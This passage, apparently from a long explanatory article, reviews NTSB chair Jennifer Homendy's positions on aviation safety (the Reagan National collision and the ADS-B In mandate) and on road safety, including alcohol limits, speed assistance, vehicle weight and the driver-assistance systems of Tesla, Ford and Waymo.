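The two sides were closer on the accident itself, and Boeing's chief executive accepted responsibility within weeks. In June 2025 the board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts and documenting the work. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections had not made Boeing fix repeated problems of this kind. Only one person on the door team had ever reopened a plug, and that worker was on vacation at the time. The board blamed the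 system that let a mistake pass rather than the worker who made it, which fits Homendy's view of human error.

The accident also revived an old argument about cockpit voice recorders. The one on flight 1282 kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody cut its power in time after the emergency landing, so investigators lost the pilots' conversation. The same thing had happened in other cases, including one in January 2023, when an American Airlines 777 crossed a runway at New York's JFK airport and a Delta jet had to abort its takeoff. The planes came within 1,400 feet of each other. Investigators are especially likely to lose recordings of close calls, because the crew may keep flying while the recorder overwrites the incident.

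In 2018 the NTSB asked for cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of audio, on both new and existing planes. European regulators already required them on new large airliners. In late 2023 the FAA proposed requiring them only on new planes because of the cost, which it estimated at about $741 million if the rule included the existing fleet and $196 million if it didn't. Pilots' unions also feared that employers would use longer recordings to discipline pilots.

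The FAA's objection deserves weight, since a voice recorder helps prevent accidents only if investigators learn something from it and others act on what they learn. But an airliner can fly for 25 years or more, so a rule covering only new planes would have left two-hour recorders in service into the 2040s. Congress sided with Homendy in the aviation act of May 2024, which required 25-hour recorders on new airliners after a year and gave operators six years to refit the rest.

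### The collision near Reagan National Airport

Since then, Homendy has spent most of her time on the worst US air disaster since 2001. On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight hit an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita over the Potomac River, as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died.

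The helicopter was following a published route along the river that had a ceiling of 200 feet and passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter at the ceiling would have had at most 75 feet of vertical clearance from a landing plane, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). Crews checking an altimeter on the ground may accept an error of 75 feet, so a permitted error could eliminate the clearance. On the night of the crash, the Black Hawk was nearly 80 feet above the ceiling, and its altimeters probably showed a lower altitude. The pilots told the controller that they could see the jet and would stay clear of it, but they were almost certainly looking at another aircraft or at none.

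The FAA already had data showing the danger. In March 2025 NTSB investigators reported that between October 2021 and December 2024 airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. A mile can be a normal distance near a busy airport, and there were about 944,000 airline flights in the period, but the 85 closer cases, about two a month, are much harder to excuse.

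In January 2026 the board put the main blame on the FAA. According to *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026), it found that the agency had allowed helicopters close to the airport with nothing to keep them apart from airplanes, had not reviewed its own data, and had not acted on recommendations to move the traffic. The board also faulted controllers for relying heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another, and the helicopter crew for failing to do so. The government has not seriously contested the main findings. In December 2025 the Justice Department admitted in court, in a suit brought by a victim's family, that federal negligence helped cause the collision.

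After the crash, the FAA closed the route and restricted helicopters near the airport. By September 2026 it had reviewed helicopter routes in four other cities and was reviewing them in six more. But a National Academies committee, working at Congress's request, found in November that important gaps remained. AIN reported that over four days that month, controllers at Reagan National had assigned helicopters no altitudes, although the route chart tells pilots to expect them. The FAA had also put "should" before every altitude on the chart, which in its usage means the altitude is not mandatory. The committee's conclusions are valuable support for Homendy because it based them on its own tower visits and 19,000 pages of FAA documents.

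### The argument over ADS-B In

Most of the political fight has been about ADS-B In, cockpit equipment that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and shows nearby traffic to the pilots. Better versions also sound an alert. Aircraft near busy airports must already carry ADS-B Out, which sends those broadcasts about once a second, but no rule requires ADS-B In. Some newer airliners have it, and many private pilots use a portable receiver with a tablet.

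The jet had an older collision-warning system, which gave the crew a spoken traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact. Near the ground, the system does not issue instructions to climb or descend, because following them could cause a crash. NTSB simulations indicated that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*.

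Homendy concludes from this that the equipment would have prevented the crash if both aircraft had carried it, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). She is probably right, but the simulations can establish only when an alert would have sounded, not what the pilots would have done next. The case is stronger for the helicopter crew, who believed they had the jet in sight. An alert showing the jet's true position would have given them most of a minute to discover their mistake.

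The Black Hawk also had its ADS-B Out switched off, under a military policy meant to protect sensitive flights, and investigators found that the equipment would not have worked anyway. Other aircraft can receive the position of a helicopter that isn't transmitting only if a ground station relays it from radar. A mandate for receivers therefore helps much less if the military can keep its transmitters off.

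FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters in July 2026 that "more situational awareness faster is better than waiting for the perfect solution", which might take six or seven years. He said the FAA could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. His argument is a reasonable case for using cheap portable receivers now, ahead of a slow program to rebuild cockpits, but a poor reason to delay writing the rule, because the agency could do both.

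In September the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations from the crash as unacceptable, including the response on ADS-B In. The FAA had not indicated whether it would pursue a rule. Homendy asked Reuters "how many more decades have to go by" before the board had to recommend it again after another tragedy. Because the NTSB was rating responses to its own proposals, the ratings reflect disagreement as much as neglect.

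The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, which would require ADS-B In and restrict the military's exemption from broadcasting. In February 2026, the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support shortly before the vote, citing cost and operational security. In April, the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10.

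According to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, the House bill was broader and tried to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations, but the board objected that the original version did not fully mandate ADS-B In. It also exempted fighters, bombers and drones from its requirement for collision-prevention equipment on military aircraft. Supporters could rightly say that the bill covered more of the accident's causes, but Homendy's side could respond that it was weakest on the measure most likely to have prevented the accident.

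Negotiators settled the civilian terms in November and the military terms on December 7. The pilots' union welcomed the civilian terms but wanted equipment built into the flight deck rather than portable devices, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). The table lists the main points of the final agreement.

| Issue | Terms of the December 2026 agreement |
|---|---|
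| Who needs ADS-B In | Civil and military aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out, with some exclusions for special and experimental aircraft |
| Deadline | December 31, 2031; some operators of existing aircraft could seek up to two more years for built-in systems |
| Type of equipment | Built-in systems on larger aircraft; portable devices allowed on some others |
| Military broadcasting | No exemption for routine flights, proficiency flights or flights carrying other federal officials |
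| FAA's tasks | Propose the equipment rule within a year; review helicopter routes nationwide |

Walsh reported in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) that special mission aircraft would keep an exception. To check that the military does not use it too broadly, the bill provides for audits, annual reviews and a before-and-after comparison by Congress's audit office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

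The deal gives Homendy most of what she asked for on ADS-B In. The main concessions are on portable devices and time. An operator with the full extension would have until the end of 2033, nearly nine years after the crash. Experience with positive train control is a reason to treat even that date with caution. Daleo (2026) noted in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* that 47 of the board's 50 recommendations were still open when the deal was announced.

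By this stage few people disputed the facts of the collision. The remaining disagreement was partly about cost to airlines and the Pentagon, but mainly about authority: whether the FAA should act without an order from Congress, and whether civilian rules should bind military flights in civilian airspace. The agreement would settle both questions largely in Homendy's favor. Congress had not passed it as of December 8, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to include it in a year-end package, probably the bill to keep the government open, which would need President Trump's signature.

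## Road safety and automated driving

Far more Americans die on the roads than in all other forms of transport combined. NHTSA, the agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, estimated 39,345 road deaths in 2024. Homendy argues, as she does about trains and planes, that people will keep making mistakes, so planners and manufacturers should design roads, vehicles and speeds to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. This is called the safe system approach. For example, the same driving mistake is less likely to kill a pedestrian at a lower speed. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates that a pedestrian's risk of dying is about 10 percent when hit at 23 mph and about 50 percent at 42 mph.

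### The 94 percent figure

For years NHTSA said on its website that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". In January 2022 Homendy told the Associated Press that this was dangerous and had to change, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*.

The 94 percent figure comes from a survey that ran from 2005 to 2007. Researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million, and normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure before the impact. They assigned it to the driver 94 percent of the time and to the vehicle or the environment about 2 percent each. In *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), NHTSA warned against reading a critical reason as the cause of a crash or as an assignment of fault. Calling the crashes "serious" was also an overstatement, because a crash could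 qualify for the survey if one damaged car needed towing, according to NHTSA.

If a driver glanced at a phone on a wide, fast road and hit and killed someone in a crosswalk, the researchers would have recorded a driver's recognition error, the most common kind. But a lower speed, a better crossing or automatic brakes might each have prevented the death. Because several changes can each prevent the same crash, attributing 94 percent of crashes to drivers doesn't mean that other changes could prevent only 6 percent. The survey was also poorly suited to finding other causes. Researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail, and they gave road design as the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes.

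Still, drivers do make mistakes in nearly all crashes. Stanford CIS (2013), an internet law center, collected several studies, including a British one that put human error or impairment at 95 percent and an American one that put driver error at 99 percent. In 2019 the NTSB itself told senators that most road deaths "can be directly linked to human error". Homendy therefore had weak support for saying of road users' share that "it ain't 94 percent" in Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). She offered no other number, and the share of crashes involving some driver error may well be that high.

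Homendy's better argument was that the 94 percent figure excused planners, carmakers and regulators, and helped companies sell automated driving as the solution. NHTSA had also used the figure this way. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) recounts that a senior NHTSA official told Congress in 2017 that human choice and error caused over 90 percent of serious crashes.

NHTSA promised to update the wording and removed the figure within days. The Transportation Department then adopted the safe system approach in a national strategy. Safety groups had been asking for NHTSA's change for years, so Homendy doesn't deserve all the credit, but the timing suggests that she hastened it. It is much less clear whether the strategy has saved lives. Road deaths have fallen from more than 43,000 in 2021, but that was a pandemic-era peak, and the 2024 total was still higher than in 2019.

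### Alcohol, speed and weight

Homendy was writing newspaper articles in favor of a lower alcohol limit for drivers by spring 2019, according to her questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee. The NTSB has asked states since 2013 to cut the limit from .08 percent blood alcohol to .05. Utah did so at the end of 2018, and NHTSA researchers found that its fatal crash rate was 19.8 percent lower in 2019 than in 2016, while the rate in the rest of the country fell 5.6 percent. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one year under the new limit, in a state where people drink little.

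Restaurant and alcohol trade groups object that a .05 limit punishes moderate drinkers when heavier drinkers cause most drunk-driving deaths. About two-thirds of these deaths do involve a driver at .15 or above, but a lower limit may also persuade heavier drinkers not to drive. About a fifth of Utah's drinkers told NHTSA's researchers that they had changed their habits. Utah was still the only state with the lower limit in February 2025, when Chapman urged Connecticut to become the second in *Oral Testimony on SB 1376 Concerning Impaired Driving*.

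Alcohol detection in cars would target heavy drinkers directly. On January 1, 2021, a drunk driver going at least 88 mph crossed the center line near Avenal, California, and hit a pickup truck head-on. Nine people died, seven of them children. The NTSB responded by asking for alcohol detection in all new cars. One design measures alcohol in the driver's breath, and another measures it by shining infrared light through a fingertip on the start button. Carmakers have worked on the problem since at least the 1970s, according to a hearing document from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

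Congress had already ordered NHTSA, in the 2021 infrastructure law, to require such technology. Opponents call it a "kill switch" and worry about who would see the data, but in November 2023 the House rejected an attempt to block funding, by 229 votes to 201. Accuracy is a harder problem. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so if every car had a detector that was wrong once in a thousand trips, these detectors would stop hundreds of thousands of sober drivers daily. NHTSA asked for comments in early 2024 but missed that November's deadline for a final rule. The mandate has not yet changed any new cars, and carmakers would get two to three years to comply with any rule.

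To reduce speeding, the NTSB wants cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which compares a car's speed with the local limit. Some versions only warn the driver, and others resist further acceleration. The board's main example is a crash in North Las Vegas in January 2022, when a driver on cocaine and PCP ran a red light at 103 mph in a 35 mph zone. The crash killed him, his passenger and seven members of a family in a minivan. He had several previous speeding tickets. In 2023 the board asked NHTSA to require at least the warning version in new cars. A warning would probably not have stopped this driver. The case better supports the board's other proposal, fitting speed limiters to the cars of repeat offenders.

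Drivers object to being tracked and overruled, and to false alerts when the digital map is out of date. The European Union has required speed assistance in new cars since July 2024, but lets drivers override it. NHTSA has not required it, and California's governor vetoed a bill to require speed warnings. The narrower idea of putting limiters in some dangerous drivers' cars has done better in the United States, with laws passed in Virginia, Washington state and the District of Columbia.

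Homendy's concern about heavy electric vehicles is a warning more than a proposal. In a January 2023 speech she pointed out that the electric GMC Hummer weighs over 9,000 pounds, and that its battery alone weighs about as much as a Honda Civic. In a head-on crash, the lighter vehicle suffers the larger change in speed:

change in the lighter car's speed = closing speed × heavier vehicle's mass ÷ combined mass

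If two 3,000-pound cars collide at a closing speed of 60 mph and lock together, each changes speed by 30 mph. If one of those cars instead hits a 9,000-pound truck in the same way, the car changes speed by 45 mph and the truck by 15 mph. Buyers of heavy vehicles therefore gain some protection but put other people at greater risk.

The main reply is that electric cars cut carbon emissions and exhaust pollution, which also kills people. Homendy accepted the value of cutting emissions and asked only that safety be part of the policy. Singling out electric vehicles is harder to defend, because gasoline trucks had long been getting heavier. According to CleanTechnica (2025), cyclist deaths have almost doubled since 2010, and many people blame distraction and the growing size, weight and power of vehicles. The federal government doesn't cap the weight of passenger vehicles. Washington, D.C., charges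 more to register heavy ones but gives electric cars an allowance for their batteries, which seems a sensible compromise.

### Connecticut, Tesla and the meaning of "self-driving"

The NTSB's worries about automated driving on public roads grew out of a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road more than five seconds before hitting her, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB then asked Arizona to require developers to apply for permission to test, to make them include a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers, and to have experts review the applications. The NTSB was still waiting for an answer in April 2026, according to its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*.

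In March 2021 Homendy submitted testimony on a Connecticut bill that took a similar approach. The bill would have required the state's transportation department to set application requirements for companies testing or operating automated vehicles (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *An Act Concerning Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). Owners and testers would also have needed at least $5 million of insurance (LegiPlex, *Connecticut House Bill HB06486*, 2021). The NTSB favors this kind of state screening because no federal agency does it.

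Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to watch the road at all times. In September 2021, as Tesla prepared to offer a trial version to more owners, Homendy called the name "misleading and irresponsible", The Drive reported. She also wanted Tesla to fix "basic safety issues" before expanding the system to more city streets, according to Gizmodo Australia.

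Those issues went back to 2017, when the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they were built for and to get better at detecting inattentive drivers. On October 25, 2021, Homendy wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had not replied in four years and was releasing new software without correcting design flaws that had contributed to three fatal crashes (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

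Musk posted a link to Homendy's Wikipedia page without addressing what she had said. Tesla did have an argument, which was that its systems only assist a driver, who must be ready to take over at any time. It had told NTSB investigators that limiting where such systems work made no sense because the driver decides where to use them. It also published figures for that summer showing one crash per 4.97 million miles on Autopilot, its simpler system, against a national average of one per 484,000 miles.

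The comparison is weak because drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and Tesla's cars were newer than average. The argument about the driver's duty is legally sound but doesn't address Homendy's point. Tesla could foresee that some people would stop watching, so it had reason to design for that.

NHTSA responded by looking for defects. In August 2021 it had opened an investigation of 765,000 Teslas after 12 crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) describes how the agency uses investigations and recalls to oversee technology that its standards, written mainly for human drivers, don't cover well. This approach led Tesla to recall about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings for inattentive drivers. But recalls usually come after people have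 been hurt, and in 2024 NHTSA linked Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, as Cantwell noted in a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Developments have mostly favored Homendy's position on the name "Full Self-Driving". NHTSA told Tesla in 2024 that its public statements implied the cars could drive themselves, according to ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. Tesla now calls the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The NTSB lists both of its 2017 requests to carmakers as open, with acceptable responses.

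### Ford's crashes and the call for standards

Homendy made her fullest recent statement on driver assistance on March 31, 2026, when the board considered two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, and the NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. Ford's driver monitoring could register a driver as watching the road when they were looking at a phone held in front of the windshield. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

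Homendy distinguishes between technology that backs up an attentive driver and technology the driver must supervise. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, she cited research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found cars with collision warnings and automatic braking had half as many rear-end crashes. The institute found no such benefit from partial automation. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and she said she avoids lane centering in her own Subaru because she would get distracted.

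The evidence supports her claim that these systems don't improve safety. There is less evidence that they make driving more dangerous, since a crash rate that hasn't fallen may have stayed the same. Homendy also noted that impaired driving, speeding and distraction were factors in the Ford crashes, so the technology was not the only problem. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, WPXI reported.

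The board asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, crash data recording and automatic crash notification on new cars with partial automation. Automatic notification would help show which systems are dangerous. Ford had no reliable way of learning about crashes that it was supposed to report. Homendy has quarreled with Tesla, but according to the Daily Herald, she said it was unfair to conclude from the company's many crash reports that its system was worse.

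### Katy and Waymo

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied that the driver had floored the accelerator and reached 73 mph (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

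The NTSB's preliminary findings in July supported Tesla. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver engaged Full Self-Driving, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed.

The finding is a good reason not to count the Katy crash as a failure of Tesla's software, though the board has not yet determined a probable cause. It doesn't refute Homendy's criticism of the name or of driver monitoring, which is based on other crashes. The crash is more relevant to her case for curbing speed, since the limit on the street was 30 mph. But drivers can override European speed assistance by pressing hard on the accelerator, so it might not have helped.

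NHTSA is still investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in fog and other poor visibility. It escalated that inquiry before the crash, a step that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The agency is also examining 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology.

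Waymo's robotaxis are a stronger challenge to Homendy's skepticism because they do all the driving. Fortune reported in November that the company had compared more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes. In 2022 Homendy had dismissed the idea that automated cars would "just fix" human error, but Waymo seems to have eliminated much of the human error behind ordinary injury crashes. The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would have only about three fatal crashes over that distance. They also don't cover driver assistance, which still requires a human to pay attention.

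The same cars have repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases by late 2025, some after Waymo updated its software. Waymo issued a recall that December, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January. In one case, according to the board's preliminary account, a remote worker responding to a prompt from the car wrongly indicated that the bus's signals were off. Reports of violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked on nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

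The school-bus cases support Homendy's demand for standards without cancelling out the injury figures, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still repeat one dangerous mistake in every car. The NTSB had asked NHTSA years earlier to check how developers planned for school buses, and it rates NHTSA's response unacceptable.

The Trump administration has moved partly toward Homendy's position. In July 2026 it was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A House bill would make companies submit a "safety case" for their automated systems to NHTSA, Smart Cities Dive reported. But Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft left out partial automation, which includes both BlueCruise and Full Self-Driving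 (Supervised).
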